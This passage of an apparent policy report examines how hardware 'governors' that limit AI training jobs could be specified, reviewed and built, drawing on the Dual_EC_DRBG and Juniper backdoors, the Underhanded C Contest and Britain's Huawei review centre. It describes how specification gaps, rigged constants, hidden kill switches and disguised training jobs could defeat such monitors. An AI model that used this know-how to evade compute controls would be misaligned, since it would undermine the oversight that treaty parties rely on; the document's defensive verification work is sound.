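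Flexible rules make this harder. Dalrymple wants the policies to be updatable perhaps every ten minutes, so that governments can respond to an emergency. If one state alone could set the threshold, it could work out the size of a rival's job in two hours, using 12 updates. Dalrymple would require a quorum to authorise updates, and would let an update permanently rule out certain future policies. The parties could use such an update to limit how often the threshold can ever change.

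### Refinement

To show that code meets a specification, provers usually show that it refines the specification, which means that everything the code can do is something the specification permits:

runs of the code ⊆ runs that the specification permits

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". Developers often go from an abstract description to a more detailed one and then to the program, proving each step separately. Together, these proofs show that the program refines the original description.

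Refinement preserves any property of single runs, so if every run the specification permits gives the right verdicts, every run of the code does too. But Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement may not preserve secrecy. Their example is a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs doesn't depend on it. A program that always outputs the secret bit is a valid refinement, because it does only what the specification permits, but it leaks the bit on every run.

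Governors would run into this problem because their reports need unpredictable numbers, including in some kinds of signature. The noninterference formula above doesn't allow random numbers, since two honest runs with the same public inputs would produce different ones. Requiring only that the set of *possible* reports be the same whatever the secrets are would allow them, but then a specification that permits "any 128-bit number" in some field would also permit 128 bits of a key.

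The stricter formula doesn't have this weakness, because if every two runs in a set look the same from outside, so do every two runs in any subset. The parties could keep this version by making each unpredictable number an explicit input from a separately specified source and leaving the code no choice about what to put in the field. They would then need to scrutinize that source as well.

### Gaps in the specification

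Most proofs about programs are conditional. If the input has a certain form and the device is in a certain state, then the output is right. Outside those conditions the proof promises nothing, and code that misbehaves there still passes. The 4,096-chip rule, simple as it is, leaves several such openings:

- Some chips may fail to reply when the governors count the group. If the specification doesn't state whether silent chips count, the code can report a 40,000-chip job as a 4,000-chip job whenever 36,000 of them stay silent.
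- The specification may define the count only for jobs up to 65,535 chips, the largest number that fits in 16 bits. A 16-bit counter then returns to zero, and a job on 69,536 chips counts as 4,000.
- A governor may forget the current job when it restarts. An operator could start a job on 4,000 chips, restart the governors, and join those chips to 4,000 more.
- Manufacturers build in debug modes so that engineers can read a device's memory. If the specification describes only normal operation, a message that switches on the debug mode can expose every secret without contradicting the proof.

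For about a decade, chip design researchers have treated such openings as a serious hiding place for malicious circuits. Earlier detection methods assumed that these circuits violate the specification under rare conditions. *Detecting hardware Trojans in unspecified functionality using mutation testing* (Fern and Cheng, 2015) presented one that leaks secrets by changing only behaviour the specification leaves open. It doesn't need a rare trigger, because no check covers what it does. *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Unspecified Functionality Through Solving Satisfiability Problems* (Fern, San and Cheng, 2017) adds that nobody can fully specify a complex modern design. A governor's policy code should be far smaller than such a design, and the difficulty of specifying large designs is a strong reason to keep it small.

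*A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions* (2021) addresses one common kind of gap. Many circuits step through a fixed set of states, such as waiting, counting and signing. Storing five states takes three bits, but three bits can hold eight values, so three values have no meaning in the design. Designers often leave undefined what happens if the circuit reaches one of them. The paper's method uses a program to explore every state and input, list the undefined steps, and follow them for a limited number of clock cycles to look for abnormal outputs. The last check would miss a hidden function that waits longer, but the list would still show designers what to fix.

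One general fix is a default rule for every input and state that the specification doesn't mention. The governor could reject only the bad request with a fixed error message, leave all other jobs running, and be required to be ready for the next request within a set time. This is fairer than having the governor refuse and lock itself until an engineer arrives, which would suit the inspecting party but let anyone who can send a malformed message shut the system down.

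### The constants in Dual_EC_DRBG

Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers, had a different kind of flaw, which lay in constants that its specification gave in full. The US standards agency NIST published it as one of four such methods in a 2006 standard. In *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, an account from inside NIST, Kelsey confirms that the constants came from the method's designers at the National Security Agency (NSA).

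The constants are two points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Anyone can multiply a point on the curve by a whole number to get another point, but there is no publicly known feasible way to work backwards from the two points to the number. The generator keeps a secret number s. Writing x(A) for the horizontal coordinate of a point A, each round does two things:

output = x(sQ), without its first 16 bits

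next s = x(sP)

Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. This person sees one output, tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, and so recovers the point sQ. Multiplying it by d gives

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

and the horizontal coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret number. From then on, the person can predict everything the generator produces, including encryption keys. Nobody else can find d, or tell from the two points whether anyone knows it. A program that follows the standard exactly contains the backdoor, and a proof of correctness would confirm that it follows the standard.

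*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces how the constants were accepted. In October 2004 Kelsey asked a colleague on the project, Don Johnson, where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. That private key is the secret that opens the backdoor. Johnson added that Q could have been generated in a safer way, but the "NSA kyboshed this idea" and had forbidden public discussion of it. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described the possible backdoor at a conference. NIST kept Dual EC, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers.

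Kelsey recalls that the standard let users generate their own points in a verifiably random way, but that as far as NIST knew nobody did. Bernstein and colleagues emphasize that the standard advised against generating new points, and that products had to use the original ones to get government certification. The option was therefore of little use to a company that wanted to sell certified products.

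The 2006 version let users mix extra data into the secret number, which in many cases stopped an attacker from following it. A revision in March 2007 added another update step after each request, officially to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the secret number, but this step also made the backdoor work again. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler change that would have protected earlier outputs without repairing the backdoor. An amendment to a governor's specification would therefore need as much review as the original.

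Newspaper reports in September 2013, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, strongly suggested that the NSA had planted the weakness, and NIST told everyone to stop using the method. Richard George, an NSA official of the period, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted the method for its own use, had expected nobody else to choose something so slow, and had been happy for others to use different constants. He also said that no critic had shown the attack working in real life. But researchers had by then substituted their own constants in several widely used security products. On a cluster of 16 processors, they could break a connection in about two seconds for the most exposed product and about an hour for two others.

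### Juniper's replaced constant

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, put Dual_EC_DRBG in the software of its NetScreen firewalls in 2008. The firewalls encrypt traffic between offices, and the US government was among the customers. Juniper used its own Q and said it passed the output through a second generator, X9.31, which would have blocked the attack.

In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) reverse-engineered the software and found that X9.31 never ran. A loop should have called it until a counter passed 31, but an earlier routine had already set the same counter to 32. The firewall therefore sent out raw output from Dual_EC_DRBG. In the same release, Juniper had increased the length of a random number that the firewall sends unencrypted, from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs about 26 bytes, so the old length would have been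 too short.

By the autumn of 2012, somebody had secretly changed Juniper's source code, replacing Q with another value and updating the expected answer in a self-test to match. Anyone who knew the secret behind the new Q could read the encrypted traffic. Juniper distributed the altered software for about three years, until an internal code review found the change in December 2015. Checkoway and colleagues bought one of the firewalls, installed their own Q, and decrypted its connections.

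Testing the output could not have revealed the replacement, because numbers from either Q look equally random to anyone without the secret. The laboratory that certified the product had missed that X9.31 never ran, and so had several experienced researchers who knew there was probably a bug in that routine.

Juniper told Congress that it had added Dual_EC_DRBG at a customer's request but refused to name the customer, according to CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help*. The company blamed the break-in on a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" and denied that the algorithm had caused or aided it. Matthew Green, one of the researchers, called the denial technically true, since the hackers got in by other means and then modified the algorithm to spy. A 2021 Bloomberg investigation, reposted on the BreachExchange mailing list, cites employees who said that the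 Pentagon had tied some contracts to the algorithm. It also cites an internal document that attributes the 2012 change to APT 5, a group linked to the Chinese government.

Whoever the intruders were, they needed to change very little, because the design already made a backdoor possible. A state that wrote a similar weakness into the governor's specification would give its rivals the same opportunity.

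### Safeguards for the specification

The simplest safeguard is a short specification, since diplomats' technical advisers on every side have to read and understand all of it. For the example rule, they might need a few pages of definitions, the three properties and the default rule. The specification has to be kept short by keeping the governor's job simple, because one that leaves out restarts and error messages to save space is worse than a long one.

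The parties should also refuse any constant whose origin they can't check. A common method is to derive constants by hashing a published phrase, which is meant to stop anyone from choosing them for a secret property. For Dual_EC_DRBG, Kelsey says that generating new points in a verifiably random way would have been the obvious choice. But in *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014) describe how a saboteur who knows of a secret weakness in some curves could still defeat this method. How hard this is depends on which justifications the public will accept. With 20 plausible options for each of five choices, such as the phrase and the hash function, the saboteur has 3.2 million plausible derivations to try, enough to find a weakness that affects one constant in a million.

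Two rival states can do better by choosing the constant together. Each picks a random number and sends the other a hash of it. Once both hashes have arrived, they reveal the numbers and hash the two together to get the constant. Neither can change its number after seeing the other's, so one honest participant is enough to prevent a rigged result. A state that disliked the outcome could refuse to reveal its number, but the refusal would be obvious.

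Each side could also write its own specification from the treaty text. Software can then search for inputs on which the two disagree, such as a job with silent chips, and the negotiators can settle those cases. This would guard against one side depending on the other's expertise. In NIST's review of the Dual_EC_DRBG affair, Kelsey (2015) reports that NIST relied on the NSA for expertise in elliptic curves that it lacked, and that the editing committee ignored or minimised outside criticism. Bernstein and colleagues recount a similar case at the international standards body ISO. Of the 24 countries that voted on ISO's own draft on random numbers, 19 approved it, but the United States objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement containing Dual_EC_DRBG. ISO's final standard included Dual_EC_DRBG. Separate drafting wouldn't catch an error that both sides make, and it needs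 expertise on each side.

Finally, the parties can test the specification itself. *Evaluating Assertion Set Completeness to Expose Hardware Trojans and Verification Blindspots* (Fern and Cheng, 2019) looks for behaviour that a set of written requirements doesn't cover, because malicious functions and honest oversights both show up there. Fern and Cheng's 2015 paper does this with mutation testing, which means making deliberate changes and seeing which ones the checks miss. For a governor, reviewers could plant a kill switch, a leak and an exemption in separate copies of the code and confirm that the proof fails for each one, and also for a governor that does nothing.

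Reviewers should change the constants as well. Juniper's generator would have passed every check with a different Q once someone updated the expected test answer, as the intruder did. Reviewers would have learned from that result that no requirement controlled where Q came from.

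## Open reference code and joint review by rival teams

Once the parties have a specification, they need source code that meets it, and each side will suspect code the other writes. They can publish a reference implementation, a single version of the source code that all parties accept, and let every party's experts read it before any chip runs it. Unlike testers, these experts don't have to guess a secret trigger, but they still have to notice the instructions that respond to it.

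### What the parties would publish

Source code alone would not be enough for a serious review. Readers would also need:

- the specification, and the origin of every constant in it
- the history of the code, with the author and date of each change
- the compiler and build instructions, so that anyone can produce the binary and compare it with the one on the chips
- the design of the governor's processor, since an instruction does only what the circuits make it do
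- the tests and any proofs, so that other people can rerun them

The private keys would stay secret, along with everything a governor collects about its chip. Inspectors should also keep their test plans secret until the day of the test, so that nobody can write code to recognise the tests, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests.

Each state would appoint a review team that it pays and trusts. Publishing the code would also let people whom no government chose, such as university researchers and amateurs, examine it. Two Microsoft employees publicly described the possible backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG, and a group of hobbyist hackers found the locks in the Polish trains. A small country that signs the treaty but has few experts of its own could have some confidence in the code if American and Chinese reviewers both approved it, since each side would want to catch the other cheating.

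### OpenTitan and Caliptra

The parties could start from OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust. A root of trust is the security component that holds the first code and keys, on which all later checks on a device depend. OpenTitan's developers publish both the hardware design and the firmware as text that other engineers can read, simulate and change. According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), the chip took seven years to develop and was shipping in Chromebooks by March 2026. The Taiwanese company Nuvoton makes it, and Google expected to start using it in its own data centres later that year.

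By then the project had more than 275 contributors and 29,200 recorded changes. Its computers ran over 40,000 tests a night, which exercised more than 90% of the design. Google considers this one of the highest standards in the industry, but the untested part of the design could easily contain a hidden function.

A buyer can also take ownership of an OpenTitan chip and then decide what code it runs and when to update it. Google presents this as a way to stop depending on the supplier. On a governor, the same feature would give control to the inspected party, so designers would have to replace the single owner with a group of states that approve code together.

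lowRISC's *OpenTitan*, the project page of the non-profit that runs it, lists what a company must obtain elsewhere to turn the published design into a chip. These parts belong to chip vendors and foundries, the factories that make chips, and they are usually closed.

| Closed part | What it does | What a hidden flaw there could do |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy source | Produces random numbers from electrical noise | Make keys and signatures predictable |
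| Analog sensors | Detect abnormal conditions that suggest tampering | Miss an attack, or raise a false alarm that wipes the keys |
| Foundry memories and power circuits | Store code and keys, and supply current | Alter stored values, or leave secrets readable |
| Vendor's software | Adapts the chip to a product | Anything that the chip's other software could do |

The entropy source would worry a rival most, because anyone who could predict its numbers might be able to forge the governor's signature, and the published code would not show that the numbers were predictable. The parties could commission an open replacement or let each other's engineers read the closed designs in a secure room.

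OpenTitan chips aren't sold on the open market either, as lowRISC notes, so an inspector can't yet simply buy a few to take apart. Anyone can still simulate the design on a computer or load it into a reprogrammable chip.

Caliptra is closer to what an AI chip would need. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022 as an open root of trust that chip designers build into larger data-centre processors, so it resembles the dedicated block that Petrie and Aarne suggest. Google reports that engineers are adapting parts of OpenTitan for it. Publishing Caliptra doesn't make the rest of the chip public, so outsiders would still have to rely on the manufacturer's account of how the two connect.

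Both projects can check what code starts on a chip, hold the chip's keys and sign reports, but they don't count the chips in a job or inspect the traffic between them. Someone would still have to write the policy code, and a rival would look there first for an exemption.

### The Underhanded C Contest

The 2015 Underhanded C Contest is a warning that reviewers may miss deliberate flaws in code. Entrants wrote honest-looking programs that would accept a fake warhead. Each program compared two gamma-ray spectra, which list how many rays a detector counts at each energy, one from a reference warhead and one from the object under test. The host country had to be able to arrange the condition that triggered the false match, and short, readable code earned more points.

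*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*, by the organiser, Craver (2016), reports more than 40 entries, about a third of which used the same trick. Dividing zero by zero produces a special value called "not a number", and any comparison with that value is false. A program that rejects an object if its score is below the threshold, and accepts it otherwise, will therefore accept an object that has no valid score. Few of these entries reached the shortlist, partly because experienced programmers look for unguarded divisions. One entrant added a guard that looked right but lacked an "&" character, so its warning never reached the part of the program that needed it.

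Linus Åkesson won with a 66-line program, which he published with an explanation in *Faking Fissile Material* (2016). The program used a number type called `float_t`. One file defined it as an eight-byte number, while another used a standard definition that made it four bytes. Neither file contained both definitions, so each was correct on its own. But the first file passed lists of eight-byte numbers to a function in the second, which read them as four-byte numbers.

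As a result, the function read only half the bytes it should have, so it ignored the upper half of both spectra. It also distorted the values it did read. Under the standard number formats, a count of 10 becomes about 2.6 and a count of 1,000 about 4.5, so a hundredfold difference shrinks to less than twofold. A host could remove most of the plutonium, leave enough to produce small peaks in the lower half, and add another radioactive material that emitted strongly in the upper half. The total would look normal and the comparison would pass.

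A tester who ran the program on two spectra that differed only in the upper half would have quickly exposed the flaw, and the program would not have compiled in a language that checks types across the whole program. The contest also doesn't show how often reviewers would catch such flaws, because the judges knew that every entry contained one, which real reviewers would not know, and nobody mixed in honest programs to test whether the judges could tell the difference.

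Other entries took their trigger from the computer instead of the warhead. In one, turning back the clock during a scan made every measurement negative, and the fake passed. Another misbehaved if somebody changed the recorded owner of a log file, and two others depended on a change in the number of available processors. Craver asked inspection experts whether such tampering was realistic, and they said they couldn't completely rule it out while the host had physical custody of the machine. Governors would sit in the inspected party's own data centres, so reviewers should treat the clock, the memory and every sensor as inputs that an opponent may control.

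NTI's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, which announced the winner, noted that there were no standards for writing or reviewing arms control code and no consensus on how to develop software that both sides could trust.

### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems now do a good deal of this reading, and several groups measured how well in 2026. Finding backdoors in a binary without the source code is about the hardest version of the task. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) tested it in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, with help from Michał Kowalczyk, one of the researchers who analysed the Newag trains. They gave AI agents standard tools for turning binaries back into readable code. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* ranks the results for 26 models. Claude Opus 4.6 found 49%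 of the backdoors and Claude Opus 4.5 found 37%.

False alarm rates varied widely between models. On a clean copy of one program, Quesma's *sozu-backdoor-detect-negative2* lists 11 of 14 models as correctly finding nothing every time. Opus 4.5 was right only a third of the time, and two other models reported a backdoor on every attempt. The work was cheap. Quesma's *claude-opus-4.5* lists a total cost of about $205 for that model's 99 runs, which averaged 27 minutes each.

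Newer models have since outperformed these, so 49% is better treated as a lower bound. Reviewers of policy code would also have the source code, and much less of it to read. But a determined state would hide its function more carefully than benchmark designers do, and it could test different ways of hiding it against the same AI models until none of them flagged it.

AI reviewers may also mistake the governor's agreed functions for hidden ones. MalTotal is a system that uses a language model to look for malicious code in public software collections. *MalTotal* (2026) reports that it flagged 1,553 of about 120,000 collections. Human checkers found that 502 of those were false alarms, mostly from legitimate programs that behave like malicious ones, such as remote administration tools. An honest governor would also look suspicious to such a scanner, because it monitors a machine, reports to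 outsiders and may stop the machine from working. Reviewers therefore have to compare the code with the specification, since the parties may have agreed to the suspicious behaviour.

Changes to existing code are easier to check than a whole program. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes LILY, an automated tool that examines new releases of a program for backdoors. Two releases of PHP, a language used by many websites, differed by more than two million lines, and LILY's reports narrowed the manual review to 11 lines on average. Across ten programs, the average report was never longer than 12 lines, and every report pointed to code that revealed the backdoor. The parties could use a similar tool whenever they amend the policy code. It would help less with the original version, which has no trusted predecessor to compare it with.

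People still have to sort the results. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, told a security conference that letting an AI agent run commands to confirm its own findings doesn't eliminate false alarms. For a governor, reviewers could apply a stricter filter by requiring each report of a kill switch or an exemption to include a sequence of inputs that triggers it on a simulated governor. Anyone on either side could then replay those inputs.

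Repairs need as much scrutiny as the original code. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026), a guide for developers, cites a study by the security company 1Password in which AI systems fully repaired complex flaws without side effects only 26% of the time. According to a later review, some of the study's instructions told the AI to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and 86% of the patches blocked the attack supplied with each flaw. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because blocking one known attack is easier than repairing a flaw completely.

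Each state would want to use its own AI systems, since a rival's model could have learned to overlook a particular pattern. For published code, a team can use the strongest models it trusts. Closed designs are harder to check this way because their owners may not allow anyone to send them to an AI company, so the team might have to use models it can run itself. In *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026), researchers ran three open models on their own server to scan 224 files. The models raised many false alarms, and the researchers called their accuracy "disastrously low". Some of those alarms may have been real flaws missing from the answer key, but the result is still a practical reason to keep as few parts closed as possible.

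### Britain's Huawei centre

The longest-running example of code review between parties that distrust each other comes from telecoms. In November 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement with the British government. The centre's staff read the source code of equipment that British phone networks used. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. From 2014 a board oversaw the work. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the accountants Ernst & Young checked every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

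In 2018 the centre had 38 staff, completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019). The NCSC believed that poor engineering, not Chinese state interference, had caused the defects. That judgement was probably right, but reading the code couldn't prove it. The board would give only limited assurance about the equipment, whatever had caused the defects.

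For the centre's first eight years, its reviewers could not establish that the source code they were reading matched the software running in British networks. They first tried to match the source to the binaries in 2011 and failed because, as the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) later explained, a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the source. Huawei promised in 2016 to provide all of it, and appears to have done so from 2017. Even then, the board reported in 2019 that Huawei's build process was too disorderly to show that the source in Banbury had produced the binaries in use. Some of the compilers did not give the same result each time.

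A year later, the centre had managed to match source to binary for eight product builds, but each match was still a special project rather than a normal result of Huawei's process. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* records eight more in 2020, as the NCSC had expected.

Several smaller problems would also arise under a treaty:

- Four British operators used five different versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one. The parties to a treaty should allow only one approved version of the policy code at a time.
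- Some of Huawei's code redefined functions with safe names so that they called unsafe ones. A reviewer who searched for the unsafe names would have missed them. The NCSC suspected that developers were sometimes hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.
- The centre normally told the NCSC, the operators and Huawei about a flaw at the same time. In rare cases of national significance it could tell Huawei later, and it did so in 2019. A state that reviews its rival's governors would be tempted to delay for longer.
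- A contract dispute in 2020 limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre reviewed. The board objected that this choice must belong to the NCSC alone.

Outside politics did more damage than any of these. American trade sanctions on Huawei also applied to the centre, which had trouble buying analysis tools until it moved into a separate company in November 2020. Tighter American rules made the NCSC doubt that it could assess some future products, and in July 2020 the government decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. The board's public reports then stopped appearing, according to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*.

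The arrangement nevertheless survived hundreds of embarrassing findings. In its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report*, Huawei described the discovery of the problems as a sign that the model was working, and the board had said the same. Huawei had a strong commercial reason to cooperate, because it wanted to keep selling in Britain. Rival states would need a similarly strong reason. Mutual inspection might provide one, since a state that obstructed the review of its own governors could expect the other side to obstruct in return.

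### Nuclear information barriers

Arms control researchers have been working since about 1990 on information barriers, which resemble the governor more closely. Before a state dismantles a warhead under a treaty, inspectors want to confirm that it is real. Measuring its radiation could confirm this, but would also reveal secrets of its design. An information barrier measures the radiation and shows only a yes or no, often as a green or red light.

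*Vintage Verification* (Kütt and Glaser, 2017) explains that an instrument can verify a warhead by checking for agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, or by comparing the object's radiation with that of a reference warhead of the same type. Both methods require authentication and certification. Authentication gives the inspectors confidence that the instrument measures correctly and that the light shows its true result. Certification gives the host confidence that the instrument reveals nothing else and is safe to use near a warhead. Kütt and Glaser call achieving both at once the fundamental unresolved challenge.

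A governor needs the same two assurances, authentication by the inspecting party and certification by the inspected party. Each step that helps one side tends to worry the other. In a warhead inspection, for example, inspectors would like to take the measuring instrument home afterward, but the host can't allow this because the instrument's memory might still hold the warhead's secret spectrum.

Random selection avoids this problem. If a host supplies ten identical barriers, the inspectors can pick one at random for the measurement and take the other nine home to dismantle. If the host has rigged one barrier, there is a nine in ten chance that the inspectors dismantle it. If it has rigged two or more, they are certain to dismantle at least one of them. The host never has to give up a barrier that has been near a warhead, and it can also take a few at random to examine itself, in case the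 inspectors have had a chance to tamper with them.

The same method would work for governors that have not yet handled secret data, provided the inspectors can recognise a rigged one when they open it. It would not reveal a flaw in the reference code, because every governor would contain the same flaw and every one the inspectors opened would match the approved version.

Red Pitaya's *Nuclear warhead verification* (2021) mentions prototypes built by the United States, by the UK-Norway Initiative, and jointly by Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, began working together in 2007. Their scientists designed and built a barrier jointly, so neither side had to accept the other's finished product. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles and Norway played the nuclear power, which made each side think about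 the other's fears. But the two countries are allies, so neither had much reason to sabotage the device.

Joint design does not ensure that the components can be trusted. Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) explains that a state that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the inspection site can make the machine give a passing result whenever it likes. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, therefore built an information barrier using the 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers. Nobody designing a chip at that time could have planned to cheat on a warhead inspection decades later. The 6502 also has only about 4,200 transistors, so experts can check every one.

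Their prototype does all its analysis on an Apple IIe. It compares two spectra with a chi-squared test, which adds up the squared differences between them after allowing for the random variation expected in each count. It can detect subtle differences between radiation sources in two to three minutes.

*Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) describes a more modern prototype that runs on the Red Pitaya, a small computer board that anyone can buy. This prototype is faster and needs fewer parts, but its chips are much too complex to check transistor by transistor.

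A governor could not run on a 6502, which performs about a million steps a second, too few to keep up with the traffic between AI chips. But its designers can borrow the preference for parts that are too simple, too old or too widely sold for a rival to have rigged them for this purpose. Kütt and Glaser wrote in 2019 that almost thirty years of research on these barriers had not produced a widely accepted system, which is discouraging, especially since a barrier has a much simpler job than a governor.

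### A procedure for joint review

These cases suggest how rival teams could review the policy code:

1. **Agree on coding rules.** The parties choose a language that checks types across the whole program. They ban floating-point arithmetic, which the 4,096-chip rule doesn't need, and forbid anyone to redefine standard functions. Every function must serve a stated clause of the specification.
2. **Match the source to the binary first.** The reviewers start reading only when both sides can build the approved binary from the source in front of them.
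3. **Read separately.** Each state's team works alone with its own AI tools. When they finish, the teams exchange hashes of their lists of findings before revealing the lists, as they would when choosing a constant together.
4. **Plant flaws.** A few people on each side hide kill switches, leaks and exemptions in copies of the code, and the organisers record how many the other side's reviewers find.
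5. **Repair every departure from the specification.** The side that did not write a repair reviews it.
6. **Freeze the result.** All parties sign the hash of the approved version, and repeat the process for every update.
7. **Select devices at random.** Inspectors dismantle some unused governors to check that they match the approved design.

Planting flaws would show what share of them reviewers miss, which the Underhanded C Contest did not measure. If each team misses one planted flaw in ten, and their misses are independent, about one in a hundred will escape both. In practice more would escape, because a flaw that is hard for one expert to see is usually hard for another.

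The overlap between the two lists also allows an estimate of how many accidental flaws remain. Suppose team A finds 40 flaws, team B finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. Team A found 24 of team B's 30, or 80%. If it found the same share of all the flaws, the total is

40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 flaws, so about four remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It assumes that all flaws are about equally easy to find. That may be roughly true of ordinary mistakes, but it is certainly false of a flaw that an expert has hidden on purpose, so a low estimate should not reassure anyone about sabotage.

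A dishonest team could still leave its best discovery off the list and save it for later. The hashes can't prevent this, but the common code discourages it, because the state that found the flaw has it in its own chips too. That state couldn't secretly repair its own governors, since they would no longer match the approved binary. It might accept the risk if no other state could exploit the flaw, for instance because doing so requires a secret key. The parties should therefore be especially suspicious of any feature that works differently for different key holders.

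### Does openness help evaders?

Published code also gives would-be cheaters a complete description of the device they have to defeat. They can run a copy privately and practise attacking it for as long as they like without being detected.

The main reply is that secrecy would not keep the code from the evaders who matter most. The most likely cheat is an inspected party, which won't accept a governor whose code it can't read. Keeping the code confidential among the parties would hide it from criminals, companies and other states, but also from independent researchers who might find problems that official teams had missed or chosen not to mention.

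How much an evader gains from reading the code also depends on the rule. If the chip count is sound, knowing that the code compares it with 4,096 doesn't help an evader get a larger job approved. But if the parties wanted the governor to recognise from patterns of activity whether a chip was training a model or only running one, an evader with the code could adjust a disguised training job until it passed, then use that version on the real chips. Secrecy would make such a rule harder to beat, but only until the code leaked. Cryptographers have long preferred systems that stay secure when the opponent knows everything except the key, and negotiators would do well to choose rules that still work when evaders have the code.

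In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that verification needs research that includes open-source, highly vetted designs for chip security and attempts by independent teams to break them. Their scheme combines chip security with other largely independent layers, six in all, including network taps, power sensors, whistleblowers and national intelligence. An evader who learned from the published code how to get around a chip's governor would still have to get around the other layers. Some of those, such as intelligence sources, can stay secret.

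AI tools have changed this argument but not settled it. Open projects now get help that closed ones don't. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one such service, which began in October 2026. But attackers can scan the same code, and they need to find only one flaw. Defenders benefit if they can repair flaws before attackers can use them, which is difficult under a treaty because every repair has to pass a joint review before it reaches a chip.

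The parties could reduce the danger by publishing the code long before they deploy it. A year of public attacks on simulated governors, with large rewards for anyone who broke one, would expose many of the flaws before any real chip depended on the code. After deployment, the parties would need a fast procedure for urgent repairs. Reviewers would have to check these repairs at least as carefully as the original code, because an emergency is a good opportunity to insert malicious code.

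## Reproducible builds and untrusted compilers

A joint review ends with source code that every party accepts, but the governors run a binary, and matching a binary to its source can be difficult. Huawei's reviewers in Banbury spent eight years unable to match the company's binaries to its source code.

Reproducible builds address this problem. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the same binary, bit for bit. Much of the practical experience with reproducible builds comes from projects like Debian, a free operating system made up of tens of thousands of separate programs, or packages.

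### How two states would compare their builds

1. **Fix the inputs.** The parties sign the hash of the reviewed source code, including the build instructions. They do the same for the compiler and every other tool the build uses, in exact versions, and each side keeps its own copies.
2. **Build separately.** Each state's engineers check those hashes and then compile the source on their own computers, disconnected from the internet.
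3. **Commit to a result.** Each side hashes its binary. It then combines this result with its own name and a random number, hashes the combination, and sends that to the other side.
4. **Reveal and compare.** Once both commitments have arrived, the two sides disclose their results. If the results match, the binaries are identical.
5. **Check the file for distribution.** Both sides confirm that the binary going onto the governors has the same hash.

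Neither state has to trust the other at any step, because each compares the distributed file with a binary it built itself. The commitments protect smaller countries that rely on both states, since a state could otherwise skip the work and repeat its rival's answer.

The last step is easy to neglect. Debian's older tests compile each package twice under test conditions, while the newer system that Levsen describes tries to recreate the files Debian distributes. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates much of this work, pointed out in its May report that only the newer kind of test can show whether someone has compromised the official build machines.

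Some software already goes through a similar procedure. The June report from Reproducible Builds (2026) describes DevGuard, a project that builds its software on GitHub's servers and again on a German government platform, then compares the hashes. It also describes a demonstration in which a Debian computer installs a package only after two independent rebuilders have signed statements that they reproduced it. Governors could apply the same rule to policy code, with one rebuilder in each state.

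If the hashes differ, they don't show why, so engineers have to compare the files with a tool such as diffoscope, which locates the differences and displays them in readable form.

### Why honest builds differ

Most mismatches have innocent causes. Levsen lists timestamps and build paths as the most common, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of the research, cites interviews in which developers also named randomness.

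| Cause | How it changes the binary | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | A tool writes the current date and time into the file | Give every tool the same fixed date, such as that of the last change to the source |
| Build paths | The binary records the name of the folder where someone compiled it | Use the same folder name everywhere, or have the compiler leave it out |
| File order | Computers list the same files in different orders, and a tool joins them in the order it finds them | Sort the list first |
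| Parallelism | Processor cores working side by side finish their parts in a different order each time | Sort the parts before joining them, or compile one at a time |
| Randomness | A tool chooses random names or identifiers | Give it a fixed starting value |
| The machine | The binary picks up the time zone or the version of the operating system | Agree on one complete build environment |
| Downloads | The build fetches a file that later changes | Store every input and build offline |
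| Embedded signatures | Only the key's holder can produce the signature, and it may contain a random number | Compare unsigned binaries, then attach the signatures |

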